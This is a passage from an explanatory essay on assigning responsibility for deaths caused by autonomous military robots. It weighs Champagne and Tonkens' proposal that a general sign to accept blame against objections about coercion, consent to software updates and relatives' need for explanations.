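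Whether the arrangement is fair therefore depends on what the general knows, what the general can refuse and how severe the penalty is. Losing a command is a reasonable penalty for a risk the general knowingly accepted, but prison for an unforeseeable death is not. Champagne and Tonkens say that if someone forces a general to sign, whoever forced the general should be held responsible instead. That pressure may be hard to prove, because an officer who refuses may simply never be promoted. Software updates also complicate consent, because a general who signs for one version in January has not really consented to the version that arrives in June. Wood expects AI systems always to remain somewhat unpredictable because they adapt to their surroundings, so even signing again for each version would mean accepting some risks that nobody can describe.

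The arrangement can also be too convenient for the army, which may lose interest in finding out which office withheld the warning once a general has resigned. A general close to retirement could sign with little to lose. In response to a similar worry, Champagne and Tonkens argue that fewer people would be willing to sign after repeated disasters. That would not help the victims of the first few, and it assumes that the public hears about the disasters.

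Sparrow thought that relatives should learn both who was responsible for a death and why it happened. They can learn from a signature who has agreed to answer for the death, but the general who signed cannot explain why it happened if he or she knew no more than they did about what the robot would do. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign. If most refused, it might be because they thought the robots too dangerous, or only because they did not trust their superiors to share the blame.
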